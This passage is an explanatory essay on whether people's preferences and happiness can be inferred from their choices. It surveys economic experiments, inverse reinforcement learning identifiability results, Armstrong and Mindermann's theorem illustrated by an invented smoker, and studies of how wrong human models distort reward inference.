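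The approach also needs its own assumptions to get round Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem. Bernheim and colleagues assume that a menu affects people only through their feelings, that the seven ratings capture the feelings that matter, and that guilt counts for as much when the computer decides as when the participant does. In their checks, weights estimated from the task with an exit predicted choices in the task without one very accurately, and people gave similar ratings whether they rated the options before or after choosing. But nobody chooses when the computer decides, so no choice can confirm that the weights still apply in that case. The approach also excludes anything a person never finds out about, as Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge, so Ines reaching a summit she didn't recognise would count for nothing.

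### When the government does the choosing

Choices about a few dollars on a screen may not reveal much about larger decisions. The 2025 revision of the paper, still a working paper, adds three surveys of about 500 people each. In one, 58 percent said they avoided thinking about financial decisions because doing so made them feel bad. In another, among people who thought more planning would improve their finances, health or career, 45 to 49 percent gave stress, feeling overwhelmed or dislike of the complexity as a reason for not planning more.

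One survey asked about raising the penalty from 10 to 30 percent for taking money out of a retirement account early, to help people resist temptation. Of those asked, 44.0 percent said they would be better off if they chose the higher penalty themselves, but only 19.3 percent said so if the government imposed it. People expected to feel much more anger and irritation in the second case.

Some of that gap may come from how people picture themselves rather than from the act of choosing. People who imagine signing up for a penalty may also imagine that they have a weakness for spending their savings, whereas people who imagine the government imposing one can picture themselves as they are. Bernheim and colleagues didn't apply their full method to these surveys, which asked about imagined situations.

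Participants in the experiment who divided money were better off when the computer made the decision for them, but people in the surveys expected to be worse off when the government made a decision about their savings. A system that learned from choices therefore couldn't correct its estimates by always adding or subtracting the same amount for the act of choosing. It would need to know how people feel about making each kind of decision.

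## Recovering a reward function when the person may be irrational

Kőszegi and Rabin showed that a person's happiness can't be inferred from their choices alone, even if they never choose badly. Real people do choose badly, and a learner that can't tell which choices were mistakes has to infer both what people want and how well they pursue it from the same behaviour. Research on inverse reinforcement learning started with the easier case of a person who makes no mistakes.

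### When the person never makes a mistake

Ng and Russell's original paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), noted that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. These always include the function that is zero everywhere. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal under this function, because no action earns more reward than any other. Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. This excludes the zero function, but the data fit the other candidates equally well, so they can't show that the chosen function is the correct one.

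*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity into a part that doesn't matter and a part that a learner can remove. The part that doesn't matter is the scale and zero point of the rewards, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the best actions unchanged. Someone who gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from four places will act the same as someone who gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 from them, so an assistant that only has to act on their behalf can use either set.

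The removable part comes from watching the person in too few environments. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a spot x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another spot, y, is rewarding too, but less so, and the agent passes through it when it lies on a shortest route to x. The learner can find out by moving the walls. If the agent settles at y instead of x once x is 11 steps away and y only 4, then y must be worth something. If each further step multiplies the value of a reward by 0.8, as in Amin and Singh's simulations, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 times as much as x.

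A learner that could rearrange the world freely would need few of these tests. It could pair off the places, let the agent choose within each pair, and repeat with the winners until only the best place remained. It could find the worst place in the same way. Then it could offer the agent a choice between each remaining place and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent was indifferent. If that happens when the gamble gives a 30 percent chance of the best place, the place being tested is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since one experiment can test every place at once, measuring a thousand places to within 0.01 takes about 27 experiments: ten to find the best, ten to find the worst and seven to narrow down the odds. Amin and Singh accept that nobody has this much control over another agent's surroundings.

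A reward function that is zero everywhere fits the observed behaviour after any number of experiments, because an agent with nothing to gain might happen to behave in exactly that way every time. Amin and Singh exclude this case by definition, requiring a learner to succeed only with agents that have something to gain.

Later work extended these results to people who choose noisily, as the Boltzmann rule assumes. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that observing such a person in two suitably different environments is enough to determine her reward function, except for an added constant. But *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that observing any number of people is not enough if the environment contains things their actions don't affect. For example, someone who enjoys sunny days more, whatever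 she is doing, can act exactly like someone who doesn't, because neither can change the weather.

The positive results require the learner to know how people's rewards lead to their actions. Amin and Singh assume perfect planning, and the 2021 result assumes a particular kind of noise.

### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person with three objects:

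- a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1;
- a policy π, which says what the person does in each situation;
- a planner p, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy.

The planner contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. One planner might always find the best action, while another does so except late at night. A pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with that planner and reward function would do exactly what this person does.

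Armstrong and Mindermann then give the learner perfect knowledge of π. It knows what the person would do in every situation, including situations that never arise, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. Their first theorem says that this knowledge doesn't exclude a single reward function:

**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

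*Proof.* Let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

The second half of the theorem is that every planner that can produce π does so under some reward function, which is true by the definition of "can produce". Behaviour therefore rules out only the planners that would not produce it under any reward function.

Watching the person in more environments helped in the maze, but it doesn't help here. Each new environment adds situations to π, and the planner that ignores its reward function can reproduce what the person does there too. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this problem with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

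### A man who smokes whenever he can

An invented example shows what the theorem means for a system that is trying to help. Marek smokes every time he has the chance. Here are four explanations:

| Explanation | Reward for smoking | Reward for declining | Planner | What an assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He likes smoking | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Keep him supplied |
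| He is weak-willed | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward, unless a cigarette is within reach, in which case he smokes it | Keep cigarettes out of his reach |
| He is indifferent | 0 | 0 | Smokes whatever the rewards are | Nothing in particular |
| He does the opposite of what he wants | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Keep cigarettes away from him, along with anything else he tries to get |

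If someone offers Marek a cigarette, all four planners produce the same action. If he likes smoking, he takes it because its reward of 1 is more than 0. If he does the opposite of what he wants, he takes it because its reward of −1 is less than 0. Under the weak-willed and indifferent planners, he smokes whatever the reward is. All four explanations make the same prediction, so a tobacco company that only wanted to forecast its sales could use any of them.

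An assistant needs to know which explanation is right, because it uses its own planning to increase Marek's reward instead of copying what he does. It would buy him cigarettes if it thought he wanted to smoke, and hide them if it thought he didn't. The weak-willed and contrary explanations both imply that he doesn't want to smoke, but they lead to different actions at breakfast. If Marek eats porridge every morning, an assistant that thinks he is weak-willed about tobacco will buy more porridge, whereas one that thinks he always does the opposite of what he wants will throw it out.

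Suppose Marek throws away his cigarettes every Sunday night, buys more on Monday and tells his doctor that he wants to quit. This looks like weakness of will, and it contradicts the first row of the table, since a man who simply likes smoking would keep his cigarettes. But a learner can make the first row fit by adding a reward for throwing cigarettes away on Sundays and another for telling doctors that he wants to quit. Speaking is an action, so the theorem covers what people say about themselves as well as what they do. The new explanation is far-fetched, but it matches Marek's behaviour, so the learner needs some other reason to reject it.

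### How much a wrong guess can cost

The assistant might hope to find a cautious course of action that turns out reasonably well whichever explanation is right. To measure how far a course of action falls short, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret:

Reg(π, R)(s) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s)

In this formula, π is the policy the assistant follows, starting from situation s. V^π_R(s) is the total reward it can expect to collect, measured by R, and V*_R(s) is the most any policy could expect to collect. A regret of zero means the assistant did as well as possible.

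In 2017 Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a result for systems that receive a corrupted reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to systems that don't know the reward function. Whatever policy π the assistant follows,

max_R Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ max_{π′,R} Reg(π′, R)(s)

The right-hand side is half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. So for every policy the assistant might choose, some reward function gives that policy at least this much regret, and by Theorem 1 that reward function is compatible with everything Marek does.

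Comparing a reward function with its negative is one way to see why. Let R and π′ be the reward function and policy that together produce the largest regret, M. Under R, the best policy collects M more reward than π′, and the assistant's policy collects an amount between the two. If that amount is in the lower half of the range, the assistant's regret under R is at least M/2. If it is in the upper half, the assistant's regret under −R is at least M/2, because π′ beats its policy by at least that much under −R.

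Suppose the assistant decides whether Marek gets a cigarette on each of 20 occasions, and each cigarette is worth either 1 or −1 to him. The regret is 20 if the assistant supplies all 20 and he would rather not smoke, or if it supplies none and he likes smoking. Supplying ten limits the regret to 10 in either case, and any other number could lead to a higher regret.

The bound doesn't show how likely the bad cases are. An assistant with good grounds for being 99 percent sure that Marek likes smoking can expect to do well by keeping him supplied, even though it can't rule out a regret of 20. But the theorem shows that his behaviour alone can't provide those grounds.

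### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data and usually prefer the simplest. A learner could do the same. Weakness of will seems to explain Marek's Sundays more simply than a special desire to throw cigarettes away, so perhaps a preference for simplicity would be enough.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A short program can print a million sevens, so that sequence has low complexity. A million random digits usually have high complexity, because the program has to contain more or less the whole list.

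They then construct three pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy but that nobody would accept as an account of what a person wants.

- The indifferent planner does π whatever the reward function is. Pair it with a reward function that is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Pair it with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 for everything else.
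- The anti-greedy planner takes whichever action has the *lowest* immediate reward. Pair it with the negative of that reward function, which gives −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

These correspond to the explanations that Marek is indifferent, that he likes smoking, and that he does the opposite of what he wants. Applied to his whole life, the greedy pair implies that he wanted to burn the toast this morning and miss his train, although it looks sensible when it covers only one habit.

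The argument that these pairs are simple takes three steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get π with one short instruction, which is to run the planner on the reward function. So π is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
2. Anyone who has π can build each degenerate pair with a few more short instructions, such as "give 1 if the action matches π, and 0 otherwise".
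3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair, whatever that pair is.

For example, if the simplest pair takes a million bits to write down and the extra instructions take 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

Ruling out the degenerate pairs by hand would still leave a problem with minus signs. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

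(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

If (p, R) fits Marek's behaviour, so does (−p, −R). Adding two minus signs turns a program for one pair into a program for the other, so neither can be much longer than the other. For the weak-willed Marek, the negated pair describes a man who loves cigarettes but otherwise pursues whatever he likes least. An assistant that accepted this description would work to make his life as bad as possible according to the original reward function.

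A learner that prefers simplicity can still distinguish between explanations that differ only slightly in complexity. Such learners usually halve the weight of an explanation for each extra bit, so 200 extra bits reduce it by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. If the reasonable pair were the simplest, the learner would easily choose it over a degenerate pair that was 200 bits longer. The mirror image is harder to dismiss, because a planner that seeks the lowest reward takes about as many bits to describe as one that seeks the highest. Any small difference in length would depend on the programming language and would not be evidence about Marek. For the degenerate pairs, the argument also requires that the reasonable pair be longer than they are.

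### Is the reasonable explanation more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it matches human judgements about what someone wants and where they go wrong. They can't define this formally, since a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem. They therefore present the claim about the reasonable pair's complexity as a conjecture and offer three arguments for it.

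First, a reasonable pair contains a lot of information about mistakes. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an error known as anchoring. A reasonable pair must imply how large this error is for each person and each purchase, and why it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Under the greedy pair, nobody ever makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy pair, everyone loses the same amount at every step.

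Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable pair has to include answers to questions that behaviour leaves open. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A pair that reflects one side of these disagreements contains information about whoever is judging, as well as the information in π.

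Their last argument is that people have spent thousands of years looking for a simple rule that separates wants from errors, and nobody has found one.

These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complicated, but π is complicated too, so we need to know how much complexity the pair adds to π. If Marek's brain has one part that represents what he wants and another that works out how to get it, the shortest program for his behaviour might describe those two parts. Specifying the reasonable pair would then add almost nothing to the program's length, and the degenerate pairs, which are built out of π, would need slightly longer programs. The failure to find a simple rule doesn't exclude this. Physicists haven't found a complete theory of the universe either, and few of them conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide.

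The analogy with physics is limited because a physicist mainly needs a theory that predicts what will happen, while the assistant needs to separate Marek's wants from his errors correctly. All the compatible pairs predict his behaviour equally well, and his brain may not be organised in a way that supplies a correct split. The shortest program for his behaviour might have dozens of parts, none of which is obviously "what he wants". Someone would still have to decide which parts the assistant should serve and which it should correct.

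The argument from disputed judgements therefore seems the strongest of the three. If people who know everything about Marek's behaviour still disagree about what counts as a mistake, a shorter program seems unlikely to settle the question. But the conjecture is unproven, and its truth could depend on a few hundred bits in descriptions that are millions of bits long.

Differences that small also depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the reasonable pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that build the degenerate pairs are short. This is a mild requirement, since most programming languages can express "choose the action with the highest number" in a line or two. But the two acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language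 reasonable in general, so they call their results semi-formal.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also penalise slow programs, and find that the indifferent planner with zero reward still does well, because it runs about as fast as π itself. Requiring a simple reward function favours that pair even more, while requiring a simple planner favours the greedy one. A learner could demand that the planner and the reward function be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. It would still allow hybrids, such as one in which Marek is indifferent on weekdays but at weekends wants exactly what he does.

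### Evidence from brains and evolution

Assuming that the learner knows π perfectly strengthens the result, because real systems know less. They see only a small part of what a person would do, so they have to estimate the policy before they can start to split it. But π contains only actions, and a critic could reasonably ask the learner to consider what goes on in Marek's head as well.

Armstrong and Mindermann support this with their own example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if he has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting as if he has them, and Alice decides to match his bet. She may want his money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and trust his confident manner more than the odds. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. If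 she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if the chance is above one half. If she wants to lose, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if the chance is *below* one half. Anyone who could read her reasoning as a program would know which motive she had.

This works because the program's variables have descriptive names, such as one for the chance of winning. Brain activity has no such labels, so researchers would have to establish which activity represents a goal and which represents a belief about Bob. They would face the calibration problem again, this time for wants instead of feelings.

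Even a complete and fully labelled mechanism may not settle what a system wants. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, describes a machine whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The machine may want to press the first button, with the switch forcing it to do something else. It may want to press the second, with the switch setting it free. Or the switch may change what it wants. Knowing exactly how the machine works doesn't favour any of these readings. Armstrong counts a person's brain wiring among the things a learner might observe, and this example suggests why he thinks that wouldn't be enough.

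The machine has only two buttons and a switch, so it is a poor model of a brain. Evidence about brains could still make some planners much more plausible than others. If damage to a particular area made people worse at getting everything they had previously worked for, it would be natural to treat that area as part of the planner. But this inference assumes that people had mostly been working for what they wanted, the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs.

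Evolution offers another way to narrow the options. Animals that did the opposite of what they wanted would presumably have starved, unless they wanted to starve. A learner could therefore favour planners that would do well at pursuing many different goals. This counts heavily against the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. But a perfectly rational planner does best on this test, and it fits everything Marek does if it is paired with a reward for behaving exactly as he does. So evolution may help a learner reject the idea that Marek hates everything he seeks, but it doesn't show that his smoking is a mistake.

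One could go further, treating evolutionary success as the goal and counting anything that reduces it as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a related idea, that apparent biases may have been good strategies in the environment where humans evolved. They object that this idea assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they consider certainly false. A woman who uses contraception may have fewer descendants, but that is no reason to think she is mistaken about what she wants.

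Some readers of Armstrong's post thought he was overstating the problem, since a few obvious rules eliminate most of the absurd explanations. One of them described picking up a kitchen knife and using it to make a sandwich, and argued that we can reject any reward function under which he would have preferred to stab himself. Armstrong agreed that each such rule excludes many reward functions, but he thought far too many would remain, and that someone who kept adding rules would end up writing the right answer by hand. The reader wasn't convinced, and neither of them had a worked-out set of rules to test. Both accepted that the rules have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

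### Preferences and happiness

Armstrong opens his post by saying that humans have no values, unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality. The theorem supports this claim only with the exception included. It proves that a complete record of behaviour doesn't determine a person's preferences if any planner is possible. It doesn't show that Marek has no preferences, or that all four explanations of his smoking are equally believable.

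People who know Marek would probably agree on one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann take such agreement as a sign that humans share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people can't have learned them from observation alone, since the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines.

A logical behaviourist would say that two pairs that produce the same policy can't describe different states of mind, so there is no fact about which is right. Even if that is true, the assistant would still have to decide whether to buy the cigarettes.

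The theorem applies less directly to happiness, because its reward function R stands for whatever the person is pursuing, well or badly, and the mathematics doesn't require this to be pleasure. If a designer interprets R as felt happiness, the proof still works, so behaviour doesn't determine felt happiness either if any link between the two is possible. But the proof doesn't cover a pulse or a brain scan, because a policy contains only actions. One could write a similar proof for those signals by imagining a body that produces the same signals whatever its owner feels. That proof would be just as trivial but much less worrying, because physiologists can study how bodies work and have good reason to reject most of the imaginable links.

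Even a learner that somehow found the right planner couldn't determine how happy Marek is. It might infer that he wants to smoke, but not whether he enjoys it. It also couldn't detect a constant amount of pleasure added to every moment of his life. A doctor who wants to know whether Marek is depressed would need to account for that constant, although an assistant that only has to decide whether to buy cigarettes could ignore it.

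## Extra assumptions that let a learner infer what people value

Most people who knew Marek would agree that he is weak-willed about cigarettes, and people make judgements like this all the time. When a visitor pushes a door marked "pull", the receptionist can't tell from her pushing alone whether she wants to come in and has misread the sign or enjoys pushing doors, but he concludes the former.

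### Normative assumptions

The receptionist is relying on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what people want or where they go wrong that can't be learned from observation alone.

One such assumption is that people err in known ways. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give an example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, people typically choose the $110. Thirty days later, when the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, some of them take the $100. Their choices show that they changed their minds, but not which choice was the mistake. Most observers would say it was the impatient one. A learner that assumes the same will give more weight to Marek throwing his cigarettes away on Sunday than to his buying more on Monday.

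A learner can also assume that regret marks a mistake. If Marek groans at the full ashtray every morning, the learner counts last night's cigarettes as mistakes. This assumes that he judges better afterwards than he did at the time, which isn't always true. The colonoscopy patients, for example, looked back more favourably on the procedure that had involved more discomfort.

A learner could also assume that considered statements count for more than impulses, and so give more weight to what Marek tells his doctor than to what he does with a packet in front of him. That would be enough to infer what he values, unless he is only telling the doctor what she wants to hear.

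In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice matches Bob's bet, which could mean that she wants his money or that she wants him to win. They remark that in practice we could tell which by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. If she bets on her winning hands and folds her losing ones, she wants the money. But this conclusion assumes that people who know the facts choose what gets them what they want. An Alice who wanted to lose, but always did the opposite of what she wanted, would play exactly the same way.

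Justifying these assumptions is harder. People often agree about who is making a mistake, but they can agree and still be wrong, as healthy people seem to be when they imagine life with locked-in syndrome. Each person could instead decide which of their own actions were mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's assessments of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

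The best defence of these assumptions is probably that a designer has to make some assumption about how behaviour relates to values. The standard Boltzmann rule already includes one, that people do most often what they value most. A designer who uses that rule and rejects every doubtful assumption about regret or impulses has still assumed that Marek likes smoking.

### Learning a person's biases from tasks with known rewards

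Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. She underestimated how long the work would take, a common error called the planning fallacy. A learner that assumed the wrong bias could make serious mistakes. If it assumed that she overvalues immediate rewards, it might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

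Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing a bias in advance. Their method has two steps:

1. Take tasks in which the person's reward function is already known. Train a neural network to produce the person's actions when given the task and the reward.
2. Keep the network fixed. In a new task, adjust a guess at the reward until the network produces the actions that the person took.

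The first version of the method assumes that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and that somebody knows what the person wanted in some of those tasks. A second version needs no known rewards. It starts with a network that plans almost perfectly, then adjusts the network and the rewards together. This replaces the second assumption with the assumption that the person is close to rational, which rules out the possibility that Marek does the opposite of what he wants.

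Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people moving around small grids. Some were overconfident and took shortcuts past dangerous squares, and others were too short-sighted to notice a large reward far away. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network plans less accurately than a conventional algorithm, and this inaccuracy did much more harm than learning the bias did good. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers would need to combine data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

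Better networks could reduce the harm, but the assumptions would remain. An experimenter can create a task with a known reward by paying people, as Cui and colleagues did with their simulated taxi. Nobody can do this for the choices that matter most to Marek. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Learning how Marek plans a paid trip across a grid might therefore reveal little about how he makes decisions about smoking.

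### Inferring beliefs and desires together

The visitor pushed the door because she had a false belief about which way it opened, not because she was irrational. Like Tomas's early exit from the concert, her push fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed a model that gives each combination a probability, an approach called Bayesian theory of mind.

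De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, explains it with a man called Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains tuna. The learner calculates

P(desire, belief | action) ∝ P(action | desire, belief) × P(desire, belief)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that shoppers pick up the wrong can 5 percent of the time and that Ben is equally likely to want either fish. If he picks up the anchovies, the probability that he wants them is 95 percent. Now suppose the learner has reason to think Ben hates anchovies, and so starts with a 2 percent probability that he wants them. The explanation that he wants anchovies then has a weight of 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, and the explanation that he picked up the wrong can has a weight of 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. The probability that he wants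 anchovies is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or about 28 percent, so the learner should probably tell him to check the label.

The model assumes that Ben takes whatever he believes will get him what he wants. It also depends heavily on the starting probabilities. The learner may have estimated these from Ben's earlier shopping, but it will have interpreted those trips using the same assumption. De Font-Reaulx calls the approach a preliminary solution to the problem that many values fit the same behaviour.

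### Inferring some values from others

De Font-Reaulx is more concerned with values that people never get a chance to show. He would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but he never has, so his behaviour hasn't shown this. Behaviour also can't yet reveal how people value new technologies or unprecedented disasters. A music service can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band from the tastes of millions of other listeners, but nobody has data on how people react to events that have never happened.

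Yet people make such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values his health. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines reason in the same way. If someone values one thing and believes that another would help to bring it about, the learner can infer that they value the second thing too. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

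V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Each Impact term is how much o changes the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ, according to the person's beliefs.

His example is Miriam, who wants to avoid flu. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0. She believes a vaccination would cut her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. The expected value with respect to flu is then −4 with the vaccination and −10 without it, so the impact is 6. If she also dislikes needles, so that r is −2, the vaccination is worth 4 to her overall. If she thought she was already immune, the impact would be zero and she would have no reason to put up with the needle.

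A learner using standard IRL might infer from Miriam's vaccination that she finds vaccinations rewarding. It would then have no basis for predicting that she will also wash her hands when flu is going round. The same problem arises in Sotala's landowner example, where a record of what the landowners preferred didn't show why they preferred it.

The inference relies on instrumental rationality, the assumption that people value whatever they think will get them the other things they value. People do not always fit this assumption. The cocaine users who kept pressing for a dose they called worthless wanted something that, as far as they could say, served none of their other goals. Inferring Miriam's motive from her vaccination is also less reliable than inferring the vaccination from her motive, since she may have had the injection only because her employer insisted.

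De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula but no experiment. He also leaves open what a learner should do when a value rests on a false belief. If Marek smokes only because he thinks it harmless, the learner could infer correctly that he values smoking and that he would stop valuing it if he knew the facts. It would still need a normative assumption to decide whether to serve his current values or the ones he would have if he knew the facts.

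### Taking account of how the person sees the situation

A person can also act on a simpler understanding of the world than the learner has. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane while she waits to cross the road. An observer who wrongly assumes she knows what a bike lane is might conclude she wants a bicycle to hit her.

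They use the word "construal" for the picture that someone plans with, and they have the learner infer it along with the reward. They tested this in three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The blocks in the mazes looked solid but had lighter squares that a walker could pass through. One simulated walker preferred the pink goal but didn't realise that the lighter squares were open, so she could reach it in only one maze and settled for yellow in the other two.

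A standard learner confidently inferred from two visits to yellow and one to pink that she preferred yellow. The learner that also accounted for her construal inferred that she preferred pink, because a walker who wanted pink and couldn't see the openings would have taken all three routes. When the walker understood the openings, the two learners performed equally well. Rane and colleagues showed the same routes to 100 people, whose judgements were much closer to those of the learner that accounted for construals.

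This learner relies on the walker to plan sensibly given her own picture of the maze. That picture must also be one the learner considers, which was easy when there were only two. The successful learner knew about the openings and allowed for the possibility that the walker did not. It therefore didn't have to share her concepts, despite the paper's title. A designer has to anticipate the ways people might see a situation, and outside a maze there is no complete list of them.

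### How accurate the model of the person has to be

All these methods use a simplified model of a person, and every such model is wrong somewhere. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. They measure the error in the model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities for each action match the person's and grows as the probabilities differ more.

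The discouraging result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as turning a dial. For any set of observations and any limit on the model's error, however small, one can construct a hypothetical person who stays within that limit but whose reward function the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In their example, roughly, someone sets a heating dial between 0 and 1, and the learner sees a single setting close to 1 and infers that she likes warmth. In fact she likes the cold, but she greatly overrates a tiny range of settings around the one it saw. The range is so narrow that she would almost never choose a setting in it, so the learner's model of how she chooses is almost perfectly accurate. The learner is still wrong about what she likes, because its only observation came from that range. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in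 practice, since the person's quirk has to fall exactly where the data are.

The encouraging result is a limit on the error. If θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward function and θ̃ for the learner's estimate, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between the person and the model)

If c is 2 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.1. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

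This result assumes that exactly one reward function fits the person's behaviour best, and that the person's policy and the learner's model are both "strongly log-concave", where c measures how strongly. This means that a plot of the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward numbers bends downwards everywhere by at least a certain amount, so it has no flat stretches and no second peak.

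When there is plenty of data, the limit holds because the hill is steep. The learner picks the reward function that fits best under its model, which is the peak of the hill. The true reward function must fit almost as well, because the model is almost right, so it sits at nearly the same height. On a steep hill it must therefore be close to the peak, whereas on a plateau it could be far away.

The condition can fail in ordinary cases. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when the unknown reward is low or high, but not when it is in between, so the curve has two peaks. Still, better models led to better estimates in all their experiments. In one, they recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's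 estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily as the researchers changed its model of the players from a near-perfect player to an imitation of these people.

That is encouraging, but the learner had to estimate only one number, the position of the landing pad. In the simulated mazes, the only unknown was the value of the goal. A reward function for someone's everyday life would need far more numbers, and many combinations of them might fit the person's behaviour about equally well.

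*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It measures the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. It requires a learner to get close to the truth for every reward function the learner considers possible, so a single counterexample makes the learner fail.

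One of their theorems implies that the Boltzmann rule fails this test if the observed behaviour is even slightly off. For example, with β = 1, the person who walks home along the river or the main road takes the river path on 50.25 percent of evenings if it is worth 0.01 more to her than the road, and on 49.75 percent if it is worth 0.01 less. An error of half a percentage point could therefore make the learner infer the opposite of her real preference.

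The reversal would send her the wrong way every night. This would do little harm if she hardly cares which way she goes, but real harm if she cares a great deal and chooses almost at random, and the same percentages fit both cases.

Skalse and Abate also show that if the learner is wrong by any amount about γ, the person's discount on later rewards, its estimate will be off by at least about 0.5 for some reward functions. For example, suppose Priya's γ is 0.9 per year, and she can borrow 900 now if she repays 1,000 in a year. To her this loan is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so she doesn't mind whether she takes it. A learner that assumes γ = 0.91 must infer from her indifference that having the money now is worth 910 to her. If it then plans for her using her real γ, it will value each loan at 910 − 900 = 10 and borrow as much as it can. If the loan were a thousand times larger, Priya would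 still be indifferent, but the error would be a thousand times larger too. A similar theorem covers mistakes about how the person thinks actions lead to outcomes.

Some errors are harmless, such as assuming the wrong β, which makes the learner get the scale of the rewards wrong but still rank policies correctly.

### How both results can be right

The two papers measure error differently. In the walker's case, the learner's estimate moves from 0.01 to −0.01. Hong and colleagues would call this a tiny error because the numbers are close, while Skalse and Abate would call it the largest possible error because the order has reversed. Skalse and Abate criticise the simpler measure because two reward functions can be numerically close and still lead to opposite policies.

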